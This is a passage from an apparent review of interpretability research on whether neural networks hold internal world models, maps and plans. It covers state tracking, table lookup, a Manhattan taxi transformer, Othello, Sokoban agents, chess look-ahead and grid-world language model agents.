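Another test listed four jobs for each person, with the relations grouped by meaning. In one version, the person does the first job and dislikes the other three. In others, the change comes after the second or third job. Attributes with similar relations lay close together in the grid's dimensions, and the boundary between groups moved when the change in meaning moved, which order alone can't explain. But in the sample texts, "but" or "yet" introduces each change, so the model may be responding partly to those words.

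A single grid that works for every subject has less support. A probe trained on texts about one subject often did worse on another, and Dai and colleagues improved the fit by shifting the activations. They calculated a separate shift for each cell, which moves every cell's average to the right place almost by construction, so the improvement is weak evidence that the grids share a structure. All the texts were synthetic, and none of the facts in them changed.

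### When the facts change

Tang and colleagues looked for a record of changing facts. Their texts describe seven boxes and then put in, remove or move objects before asking about one box. With Alice and Bob in place of the objects and countries in place of the boxes, a short version would be:

```
Alice is in France. Bob is in Thailand.
Move Alice from France to Thailand.
Thailand contains
```

The model should answer with both names. If it updated a record of the whole world as it read, that record should be available at the end, whichever box the question was about. Tang and colleagues trained two sets of linear probes on the last token in CodeLlama-13B, one to predict which box holds each object and the other to predict only whether the object is in the box being asked about. The table gives the results for objects that the text mentions.

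| Probe | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Which box holds the object? | below 0.3 | about 0.12 |
| Is the object in this box? | near 0.9 | about 0.5 |

The first probe has eight possible answers (including "none") and the second has only two, so the gap in accuracy exaggerates the difference. But an accuracy below 0.3 is still far too low for a usable record of the world.

The model seems to gather the relevant mentions in parallel once the question identifies the relevant box. Probes found the box's earlier states in about the same layers as its final state, but less accurately. If the model were instead working through the changes one at a time after the question, with each layer handling the next change, earlier states would be easiest to read in earlier layers.

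The model handles adding an object much like an ordinary statement of where an object is. It uses partly different attention heads in the two cases, but both sets of heads pass on the order of the objects in the same subspace.

### Removed from one box, missing from all

Removal works differently. After "Remove Bob from Thailand", CodeLlama ranks "Bob" lower among the possible answers, to some extent even when the question is about France. Tang and colleagues trained a probe to detect that an object had been removed from a particular box, and it succeeded at both the object's name and the box's name in the instruction. Erasing this information at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, but erasing it at the box's name did not. The model therefore doesn't appear to use the information about which box the object was removed from, even though the probe can decode it.

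This global tag gives correct answers in the original benchmark, where each object exists only once. The tag should fail when an object is still somewhere else, so Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such cases. The table shows how often a model wrongly left the object out. The examples again use people and countries.

| Case | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
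| Removal from the wrong box | Bob is in Thailand. Remove Bob from France. Who is in Thailand? | 84% | 49% |
| Two objects with the same name | There is a Bob in France and another in Thailand. Remove Bob from France. Who is in Thailand? | 56% | 27% |
| An object put back | Remove Bob from Thailand. Put Bob in France. Who is in France? | 62% | 1% |

The first instruction is odd, and a person might also take it for a mistake, but the other two are clear. Erasing the tag in a single layer corrected 59% to 74% of the errors in the first two cases, good evidence that the tag causes them. In the third case it corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's errors, probably because the model also has to work out which instruction came last. The larger model made almost no errors in that case, so the tag may matter less in newer models.

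### How both findings can be true

The two studies looked for a record in different places. In the grid, each attribute's own vector holds its address, so the record is spread over the text, whereas Tang and colleagues looked for the whole world in the last token's vector. A model can label "France" and "Thailand" at their own positions in the text without copying both labels to the last token. According to Dai and colleagues, the model also retrieves an attribute only when a question supplies the address. The grid is then a way of finding facts in the text, much like a book's index.

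Such an index is hard to update. By the time a left-to-right model reads that Alice has moved to Thailand, it has already computed the vector at the first "France" and can't change the address there. It can only add a new entry at a later position and resolve the conflict when it reaches the question. The removal tag is consistent with this, since it marks a later mention of the object and leaves the original entry unchanged.

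The architecture does not rule out a complete record, since Othello-GPT recomputes the whole board after each move. But its training made nearly every prediction depend on the board, whereas the next word in ordinary text rarely depends on the contents of every box. Li, Nye and Andreas had a different advantage, because their encoder had access to the changes before it finished computing the vectors for the initial description.

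A direct test would apply the grid probe to texts in which facts change. After Alice moves from France to Thailand, both "France" and the new mention of "Thailand" should have the address for Alice's country. Changing the new mention's address to an unused cell should then make the model answer "France" again. If "France" had lost its address after the move, the model would be doing more updating than the box experiments suggest.

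### Finding a cell in a table

In a literal table, the layout of the text provides the grid. The facts about Alice and Bob could look like this:

```
name  | born  | lives
Alice | Japan | France
Bob   | Spain | Thailand
```

To find where Bob lives, a model has to combine Bob's row with the third column. *How Do Language Models Understand Tables?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages in Qwen3-4B. Up to about layer 16, the model matches the words in the question to the row and column headers. In layers 17 to 23 it locates the cell, and after that it passes the cell's contents on to the answer.

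The model finds rows and columns in different ways. Removing 20 heads that match row names lowered accuracy from 94.4% to 5.2%. Removing 20 heads that match column names lowered it by only 6.6 points, less than removing 20 random heads did. The model seems to find columns by counting the vertical bars. A probe's estimate of the column number rises along each row and resets at the line break. Patching the heads that best encode this number at the bars reproduced about 96% of the effect of swapping columns, compared with under 3% for the heads that best encode it at the cells.

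The column number also behaves like a position on a line. Zhang and colleagues averaged the differences between the vectors of neighbouring column headers and added multiples of that average to steer the model to other columns. For example, moving one column left from "lives" should change "Thailand" to "Spain". Two shorter shifts combined worked about as well as one long shift, although shifts to the left had weaker effects. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) also reports features for row and column numbers, with a geometry like the one its model uses to count characters.

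Another of their tests is less informative. Zhang and colleagues searched for heads whose attention is strongest when the column in the question matches the cell's column, and kept the 20 with the clearest match. But they gave the vectors rotary position codes for those same column numbers, and such codes can favour matching positions anyway.

*A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar sequence in the attention of 16 models on 2,000 questions about tables. Early layers attend to the whole table, middle layers concentrate on the relevant cells, and late layers strengthen the influence of those cells. Blocking attention to the table in the first or second quarter of the layers lowered accuracy by 44 to 65 points. Blocking it in the last quarter did little harm in Llama models. In Qwen models it did as much harm as earlier blocking, so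 their late layers may still be retrieving facts.

Attention in the middle layers also helps predict mistakes. In 200 simple lookups, layers 10 to 15 failed to attend to the correct cell in 74.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors and 52.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's. But even when these layers did attend to the correct cell, the models answered correctly only 71.2% and 65.6% of the time, respectively.

### Row by row or column by column

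If models match some labels by name and find others by counting, the order in which a table is written should affect which facts they lose. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve*, tested this with the same tables in two formats:

```
row by row                     column by column
columns: name born lives       name:   Alice   Bob
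Alice   Japan   France         born:   Japan   Spain
Bob     Spain   Thailand       lives:  France  Thailand
```

Every table had 256 cells, in shapes from 64 rows by 4 columns to 4 rows by 64 columns. Three small models, with about 3 to 4 billion parameters each, had to find a given value in one column and return the value from another column in the same row. The row format scored 42 to 54 points higher than the column format on the tallest tables, but 35 to 59 points lower on the widest.

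The errors of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B show what each format loses in its worst case.

| Table and format | Correct row | Correct column | Correct cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rows, 64 columns, row by row | 69.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 64 rows, 4 columns, column by column | 7.0% | 77.0% | 6.7% |

In the wide table, the model usually found Bob but reported the wrong fact about him. In the tall table, it reported the right kind of fact but about the wrong person. Each format keeps one relation together in the text, and the model has to work out the other from position.

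The column format also puts each header beside its values, so the comparison changes two things. A further experiment with 16 table shapes separated them. Accuracy was 6.0% when the column format listed all its headers at the top, 36.4% when it put each header beside its values, and 34.0% for the row format. Grouping a column's values together is therefore not enough without the header beside them.

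These results fit the counting mechanism, because the column numbers that Zhang and colleagues decoded became less accurate as tables grew. But Ma and colleagues didn't examine their models' internals, and larger models may do better. Width alone also doesn't always make a task hard. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), a model could find and copy one column among up to 60 others with almost no errors. That task is easier in one respect, because many example rows show which column to copy.

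Reading direction may also play a part. *From Table to Cell* (2026) compares left-to-right models with diffusion language models, which can attend to text on both sides of a token. The diffusion models' attention more closely matched human judgements of which cells matter, and it changed less when the rows were reordered. The two kinds of model were also trained differently, so the direction of attention may not be the only cause.

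## Whether navigation errors show that the internal map is wrong

A model that gives an impossible route may have a wrong map, or it may have a correct map but track its position on it incorrectly. Outputs alone are often not enough to tell which is true, and researchers have drawn opposite conclusions about the same transformer trained on routes through Manhattan.

### Legal turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues took the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides and turned each ride into a line of text with an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "N", "E" or "SW". The line does not give the taxi's position along the way. The underlying map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets.

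They trained transformers from scratch on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. All three models did very well by the usual measures. Their next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

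However, checking whether next moves are legal is a weak test. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns that hold 1,000 discs each, and any column that isn't full is a legal move. A program that picks columns at random, with no record of the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because no move is illegal until a column fills up.

### Two routes to one corner

Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. On a regular grid of two-way streets, these two routes from the same start lead to the same corner:

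```
route 1    N N E E
route 2    E E N N
```

If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, a continuation of any length that is legal after one is also legal after the other. The compression test checks whether a model's predictions reflect this. It samples 30 continuations from the model after one route and scores them after the other. The pair passes only if every token in every continuation gets a probability above 1%.

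The distinction test compares a route to state *q*<sub>1</sub> with a route to a different state *q*<sub>2</sub>. Some continuations are legal from *q*<sub>1</sub> but not from *q*<sub>2</sub>, and the shortest of these form the boundary between the two states. Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that is actually legal from *q*<sub>1</sub> but not from *q*<sub>2</sub>.

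| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Altered shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model almost always distinguishes different places, but half the time it fails to treat two routes to the same place alike. It would have scored 100% on this second measure, called compression, if the test had used continuations of only one move.

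The compression test is very strict because a single bad move among 2,400 (thirty continuations of 80 moves) is enough to fail. If each move independently had a 0.03% chance of falling below the threshold, about half of all pairs would fail. The distinction test creates a different problem for the other two models. A model trained only on shortest paths can be expected to give legal but pointless turns less than 1% probability, and the test counts those turns as rejected.

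A model can do well on the compression and distinction tests. Othello-GPT, trained on random games, scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, while the version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression. Some language models of the time also did poorly. GPT-4 solved every three-person seating puzzle when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated further clues consistently only 21% of the time.

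### The rebuilt map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their algorithm puts every intersection in its true place and uses real streets where it can. If a turn has no matching street, the algorithm adds one, choosing the end point that makes the largest number of the following turns legal. The resulting map has streets that pass over other streets, and streets labelled north-west that head east.

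Occasional errors might produce such a map even if the model's own map were good. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and changed one direction in some of them, matching the model's error rate. The map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. However, the control imitates only one kind of error. When a single direction is wrong, the remaining turns usually still fit the true streets, and the algorithm can repair the route with one short false street. If the model instead tracks its position incorrectly, its later turns fit some other corner, and the algorithm has to draw a street towards that corner.

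Detours made the models much less reliable. When the researchers replaced a tenth of the turns with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path model fell from 99% to 6%. The random-walk model was far more robust, but it completed only 51% of routes when three quarters of its turns were replaced. These failures would matter to anyone using such a model for navigation, whatever its activations contain.

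### What a model assumes about new data

A map should also help a model learn new facts about the same world. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by giving each Othello board a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuning a model on 100 labelled examples. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that organises games by board should give the same label to move sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different labels to sequences that lead to different boards.

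A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is an uninformative model and 1 is a perfect one. A network that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained transformer was especially likely to give different boards the same label when they had the same legal moves. This is compatible with the successful board edits in Othello-GPT, because a model can use the board to find legal moves and still rely on other features, such as the set of legal moves, when it fits a few new examples.

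The most striking result concerns planets. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned from 10 million simulated solar systems and predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly (*R*² above 0.9999). After fine-tuning to predict the gravitational force on a planet, it did badly. Vafa and colleagues then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. Newton's law has the form

*F* ∝ *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*²

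where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance. For five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, one of them *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19 *m*<sub>1</sub>)). With predictions from a method that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it found Newton's law every time. A formula search always returns something, so the odd formulas probably mean only that the model's predictions follow no simple law.

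Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of this failure to the input format. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and the initial token vectors did not encode that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, a linear readout of position from these vectors reached an *R*² of only about 0.86. They instead trained models on plain coordinates with some noise added, and varied how many past positions the model could see. The table shows the *R*² of linear probes on these models for two kinds of quantity.

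| Past positions visible | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions *r*<sub>t−1</sub> and *r*<sub>t</sub>, the next one is approximately 2*r*<sub>t</sub> − *r*<sub>t−1</sub> + *a*(Δ*t*)², so the model needs the acceleration *a*, and therefore the force. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse and continue the curve, which also gave more accurate predictions. A model that hasn't learned Newton's law may therefore have learned Kepler's, and a test for one proposed world model can miss another that serves the training task better. The evidence comes only from probes, and the sun had the same mass in every orbit. In the original data its mass varied, so two positions would not have been enough to determine the third.

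### Inside the taxi model

Beckmann and colleagues examined the activations of the random-walk taxi model. They computed a direction for each intersection by averaging the residual stream over many visits to it and subtracting the overall average. At layer 18, these directions identified the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. The edits are the more important results, because the earlier probe had already shown that position is decodable.

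In the teleportation test, the taxi is at an intersection *X*, one move from its goal. Another intersection *T* is also one move from the goal but requires a different turn. The researchers changed the activation *h* at layer 11 to

*h* + 1.5 *u*<sub>T</sub> − 1.5 *u*<sub>X</sub>

where *u*<sub>T</sub> and *u*<sub>X</sub> are the two directions. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the turn that leads from *T* to the goal. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time with the directions of random intersections. Over a much larger set of cases, the edit worked more than half the time for 94% of the intersections tested.

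The model also represents the streets, though somewhat less cleanly. One can read the exact set of legal turns from the intersection's direction for 99.4% of intersections. To test where the streets lead, Beckmann and colleagues inserted an intersection's direction, gave the model a turn, and checked which intersection's direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of 8,934 streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Linear probes found the next intersection 89.2% of the time, even from intersections left out of their training. Manhattan's regular layout may have helped these probes, since "one block north" is a similar shift in many places.

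The model relies on its earlier position estimates to keep track of where it is. When the researchers erased these estimates, they could decode the current intersection only 14.8% of the time, down from 99.8%. When they kept the last six, they could decode it 91.7% of the time.

Finally, the model has what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass, a plane in the activations where the angle gives the direction from the current intersection to the destination. They read this direction with a median error of 18.1°. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi's path over the next 12 moves followed it with the same median error. Removing the compass left over 99% of turns legal, but for destinations 18 to 32 moves away, the share of rides that reached them fell from 94% to 23%. Finding legal turns and heading for a destination therefore depend on different parts of the model.

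### How a good map produces wrong turns

The model stores directions for 4,516 intersections in superposition. The residual stream has 1,600 dimensions, and 244 of them contain 90% of the variation between intersections, so the directions can't all be perpendicular. On average, an intersection's direction is only 48° from its nearest neighbour's.

This overlap creates interference. Let *w* be the strength of the activation along the true intersection's direction. Another intersection, at an angle θ to it, then has a strength of

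*w* cos θ + *e*

where *e* comes from everything else in the activation. The wrong intersection overtakes the true one when *e* is greater than *w*(1 − cos θ). The table applies this formula to typical values that Beckmann and colleagues measured. The last three columns give the *e* that a wrong intersection needs.

| cos θ | Legal turns shared with the true intersection | *w* = 509 | *w* = 360 | *w* = 171 |
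|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | all | 178 | 126 | 60 |
| 0.38 | a third | 316 | 223 | 106 |
| 0.08 | none | 468 | 331 | 157 |

Typical noise along an intersection's direction is between 50 and 60, but among thousands of candidates, a few will have two or three times as much. When the position signal is strong, almost no other intersection can score higher than the true one. When the signal is only 360, a similar intersection sometimes can, and at 171 even an unrelated one can.

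The second column explains why many of these errors do no harm. Intersections with the same legal turns have similar directions. Beckmann and colleagues call this affordance packing, where an affordance is an action that a situation permits. The directions for 91% of intersections are closer to the average for their own legal-turn group than to the average for any of the other 103 groups. If the model confuses two corners that both allow only north and east, its next turn is still legal, and it can use its earlier position estimates to correct the mistake.

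The packing appears early in training. After 3,000 training steps of a smaller model, the researchers could decode the exact legal turns for 98% of intersections, but could reliably decode only 22% of the intersections themselves. The model apparently first learns which turns are possible, then separates the intersections that share the same legal turns. This suggests another interpretation of the 2025 Othello results, in which boards with the same legal moves tended to get the same label. Those boards may have similar representations and still be distinguishable.

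The position signal weakens most when the taxi has already made many moves and still has far to go. Training almost never includes this situation, because the typical training ride starts nine moves from its goal. The rides used to rebuild the map, which Beckmann and colleagues call stress rides, typically start 32 moves away. The model made an illegal turn on 8.5% of these rides. In 5.4% of states, the taxi was at least 60 moves into a ride and had at least 20 to go, and 57% of the illegal turns happened in these states.

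When three quarters of the turns were replaced, 25.6% of detour rides ended in an illegal turn. A single forced turn did not noticeably weaken the signal, but repeated forced turns kept pushing the taxi away from its goal and onto routes to which the model assigned low probability. Both are associated with a weak signal.

The causal evidence for this explanation is good. When the researchers weakened the signal and added noise in states where the model had its position right, it began to make illegal turns. They also divided the model's real errors into four main types, ranging from those where the correct intersection was still the strongest to those where an unrelated one was. Removing the noise reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 63% to 90%, depending on the type.

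They also explain the compression scores differently. In 146 pairs of routes, the activations at the end of both routes identified the correct shared intersection every time, including in the 94 pairs that failed the test. When the researchers kept pairs of routes fixed and moved only the destination, the score fell from 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away to 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away. So the model represents the two routes as ending at the same corner, and goes wrong later, somewhere along the continuation.

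### What repairing the signal restores

If the internal map is good and only the position signal fails, supplying the correct position should reduce navigation errors. Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing the true intersection at layer 11 after every move.

| Test | Before | After | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress rides without an illegal turn | 91.5% | 97.3% | 68% |
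| Detour rides completed | 63.1% | 71.9% | 24% |
| Compression | 0.524 | 0.691 | 35% |

The detour figure before the repair is higher than the original 51%, which came from a much smaller sample. The repair removes most of the illegal turns on stress rides, but most of the detour failures remain. Stronger edits or edits at several layers might do more. For now, the explanation accounts well for illegal turns but less completely for failures to arrive. Because the researchers supplied the correct position from outside, the repair shows that the rest of the model can use that information, but it doesn't show that the model could produce it.

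For the random-walk model, the rebuilt map is therefore poor evidence that the internal map is incoherent. Vafa and colleagues were right that a model can predict next turns well and still have serious weaknesses, and their tests did find weaknesses. They were probably also right that the two models trained on shortest paths have incoherent maps. In these models, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 13% and 17% of intersections, and teleportation worked more than half the time for only 15% and 17%. The decoding figures depend on the method, since a trained probe did much better than averaged directions on one of the models, but the teleportation results also suggest incoherent maps.

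A high compression score doesn't prove that the map is good either, because a model can continue two routes in the same wrong way. Early in its training, the smaller model scored 0.40 although only 2% of its stress rides stayed on the streets. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training a model to predict several tokens at once improves compression on the taxi benchmark but slightly lowers distinction precision. These scores don't show whether the map improved or the model just lost track of its position less often.

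One model can navigate better than another without having a better map. Two smaller random-walk models completed about 78% of detour rides, more than the large one, although all three had about equally good maps. The smaller models lost track of their position less often, perhaps because they had trained for six passes over the data instead of one.

The detailed reanalysis covers one network that stores one fixed city in its weights and had billions of training tokens to learn it from. When a model has to build its map from the prompt, an error could just as easily come from a missing edge in the map as from the model losing track of its position. The reanalysis shows that a model can have an accurate map and still navigate unreliably, but not how common this is.

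### Fine-tuned planners

Language models fine-tuned to write plans show a similar gap between activations and outputs. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on two classic planning problems, stacking blocks and delivering packages by plane. The training plans were optimal plans, random walks, or random walks that never return to an earlier state. On new problems of the same size, the models reached the goal about 99% of the time.

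The researchers then stopped at a random step and listed every possible next action, valid or not. Linear probes on the middle and later layers separated valid from invalid actions almost perfectly for all three kinds of training, but the models' output probabilities did not. The table shows how often a model ranked every valid action above every invalid one.

| Training plans | Blocks | Packages |
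|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 80% | 82% |
| Random walks without returns | 36% | 33% |
| Optimal plans | 9% | 4% |

Emami and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' internal representations can be better than their outputs suggest. But part of the gap comes from how the models were trained. A model trained on optimal plans learns to predict the best next action, and by that standard a valid action that leads away from the goal is as wrong as an invalid one. The model's low score doesn't show that it would choose an invalid action, and it almost never chose one.

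The probes also recovered only part of the state, showing whether the robot arm was empty but not reliably which block was on which. With six blocks instead of the three to five used in training, models trained on plain random walks reached none of their goals, compared with 53% for walks without returns and 59% for optimal plans. The probes for valid actions stayed accurate for all three kinds of training data. Emami and colleagues didn't edit the activations, so the models may not use the representation of validity. The taxi model does use its representation of position, because editing that position changes the turns it makes.

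### Matching structure and its use

Some philosophers draw a similar distinction. They hold that a system represents something only if its internal structure matches the structure of that thing and the system uses the match. A match alone is too easy to find, because with thousands of vectors and a free choice of which relations between them count, one can match almost anything. Requiring the system to use the match rules out matches that an outside observer can find but the system doesn't use.

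Beckmann and colleagues suggest that the taxi model meets both conditions, the first through its intersections and streets and the second through teleportation. A linear readout of the intersection directions also predicts latitude and longitude with an *R*² of 0.99, compared with about 0.5 in an untrained network. But they found no evidence that the model uses these coordinates, so the coordinates have not been shown to meet both conditions.

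It is also unclear what such a structure represents. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines this question for models like GPT-4, whose inputs, outputs and training data are all text. The taxi model likewise receives only lists of directions, so one could describe its internal map as a map of Manhattan or as a summary of which directions follow which. The experiments can't show which description is correct, because the training routes came from the street map and both descriptions predict the same turns.

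## Whether plans and goals can be read from activations

A plan specifies which of the possible moves on a map a system is going to make. The taxi model has a map of the streets and a rough heading towards its destination, but these are not a list of turns. Reading a plan is also difficult in a way that reading a map isn't, because future behaviour is often predictable from the present situation. A probe may therefore predict what a system will do even if the system has planned nothing.

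### Pushing boxes in Sokoban

The clearest evidence of plans comes from studies of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agents are mainly recurrent networks, not transformers. They keep a running state with a separate vector for each square, update it three times before every move, and learn by trial and error without a built-in model of the game.

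Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained linear probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can be "never". In a simplified level with one box (B) and one target (T), the box probe should produce these arrows:

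```
level              decoded pushes
# # # # # #        # # # # # #
# . . . T #        # . . . T #
# . . . . #        # . . . ^ #
# . B . . #        # . > > ^ #
# . . . . #        # . . . . #
# # # # # #        # # # # # #
```

Each probe read only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. These probes did far better than probes that read the board itself, and adding the neighbouring squares barely helped. The agent therefore seems to store each step of the plan at the square where it will happen. The decoded routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time, and the agent replaced some routes that turned out to be blocked. The decoded plans became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

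To test whether the agent follows these plans, they built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a direction vector that pointed the agent or the box onto the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: probe vectors | Agent's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
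|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results with random vectors varied greatly from one set to the next, so the box test in the third layer is the most convincing. The edit specified only the start of the long route, and the agent had to fill in the rest.

Agents are harder to steer on ordinary levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and tested it on difficult levels. A probe of its activations predicted box pushes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy.

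| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the agent's action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4% | 49.3% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3% | 4.6% |

Following many of the failed box edits would have made the level unsolvable. The success rate for boxes rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked. Edits to the agent's direction succeeded less often than the 90% or more that Bush and colleagues reported, but the experiments differed. Bush and colleagues used levels that always had a second workable route, and they edited the whole short route, whereas editing a single square leaves the rest of the old plan in place. The last row covers the closest thing to an immediate goal in these experiments, and editing it hardly ever changed what the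 agent did.

Having a plan is also different from searching for one. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They found no sign that the agent assigns a value to each plan, though they have low confidence in this negative result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agent can still drop a bad route. The agent's weights extend a path one square at a time from both ends. Obstacles carry negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it. This form of backtracking doesn't require comparing complete plans.

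### Looking ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, a transformer with one token for each of the 64 squares. The network normally guides a search program, but they used it alone, so it took one position as input and assigned a probability to each legal move. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker version doesn't. The winning line in each puzzle includes at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

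For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the board that altered Leela's move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then patched activations from the altered board into the original run, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the player's *next* move would land lowered the log odds of the correct current move by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the current move's destination, patching the remaining square with the largest effect lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

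One attention head in layer 12 moves information from the destination of the next move to the destination of the current move. Setting that single attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe also identified the player's next move with 92% accuracy.

So a representation of a later move influences the choice of the current move. Leela processes each new position from scratch, so it doesn't store the later move and then play it. Jenner and colleagues also selected puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, many of which involve sacrificing a piece. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's first move. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that Leela can process information up to seven moves ahead and considers several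 lines of play, but that this varies greatly with the position.

Leela can also find the right move by looking ahead and then play a different one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities. In thousands of puzzles, a middle layer gave the winning move the highest probability, but the final output was a different move. Patching, attention edits and probes gave much the same evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles as in those Leela solves, so a monitor that read only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move. The late layers tended to favour safe play, and Leela often played a quiet move instead of a sacrifice. When the researchers steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

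### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for both a map and a plan in the activations of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B. They gave the model text grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with symbols for walls, open cells, the agent and the goal, and asked it for one move at a time.

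Behaviour alone gave mixed evidence about the model's goals. The model reliably fetched a key when a locked door blocked the way. But when there was no door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. A goal-like object can evidently affect the model's route even when nothing in the prompt makes the object useful.

To recover a map, the researchers took activations from the formatting tokens just before the model began its reasoning. They trained a probe to predict what was in a cell from these activations and the cell's coordinates. A probe with one hidden layer was right about 70% of the time and did best on 11-by-11 grids, at 75.7%. It placed the agent and the goal less than two steps from their true positions on average, even in the largest grids, but was less reliable on walls.

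The map is therefore coarse, and overall accuracy probably overstates its quality. In an 11-by-11 grid with a solid outer wall, 40 of the 121 cells never change, and a probe can learn those from the coordinates and the size of the grid.

A linear probe scored only 39.1% on the same grids, which Arghal and colleagues take as a sign that the model encodes the map nonlinearly. But for each type of cell, their linear probe computes a score of the form

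*w* · *h* + *ax* + *by* + *c*

where *x* and *y* are the coordinates. Every cell of a grid comes with the same *h*, so the difference between two cells' scores depends only on their coordinates, whatever the grid looks like. Such a probe can hardly locate the agent, however the model encodes its position. A separate linear probe for each cell, as in the Othello experiments, would be a fairer test.

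After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the map fell from about 75% to 60%, but the next move became easier to decode. A small decoder, trained to predict up to ten moves at once, identified the first move 66.5% of the time after reasoning and 41.5% before it, compared with 25% for guessing. For sequences of more than four moves, the decoder did better with activations from before reasoning, from which it got the first five moves right 7.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the overall route to representing the immediate choice.

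Their chance level for five moves is 0.25<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.1%, which is too low a baseline because routes contain straight stretches. If each move repeated the previous one 60% of the time, always guessing five steps to the right would succeed 0.25 × 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or 3.2%, of the time. The figure for the first move after reasoning is also hard to interpret, because by then the model has usually written down its answer, and a decoder could be picking up a decision that is already in the text.

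Arghal and colleagues also checked whether the model's moves that were wrong in the true grid were right on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% were. In open space, though, two of the four directions usually lead closer to the goal, so even an arbitrary move would often be right on the map. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were right in the true grid, so many of the map's errors probably come from the probe rather than the model.

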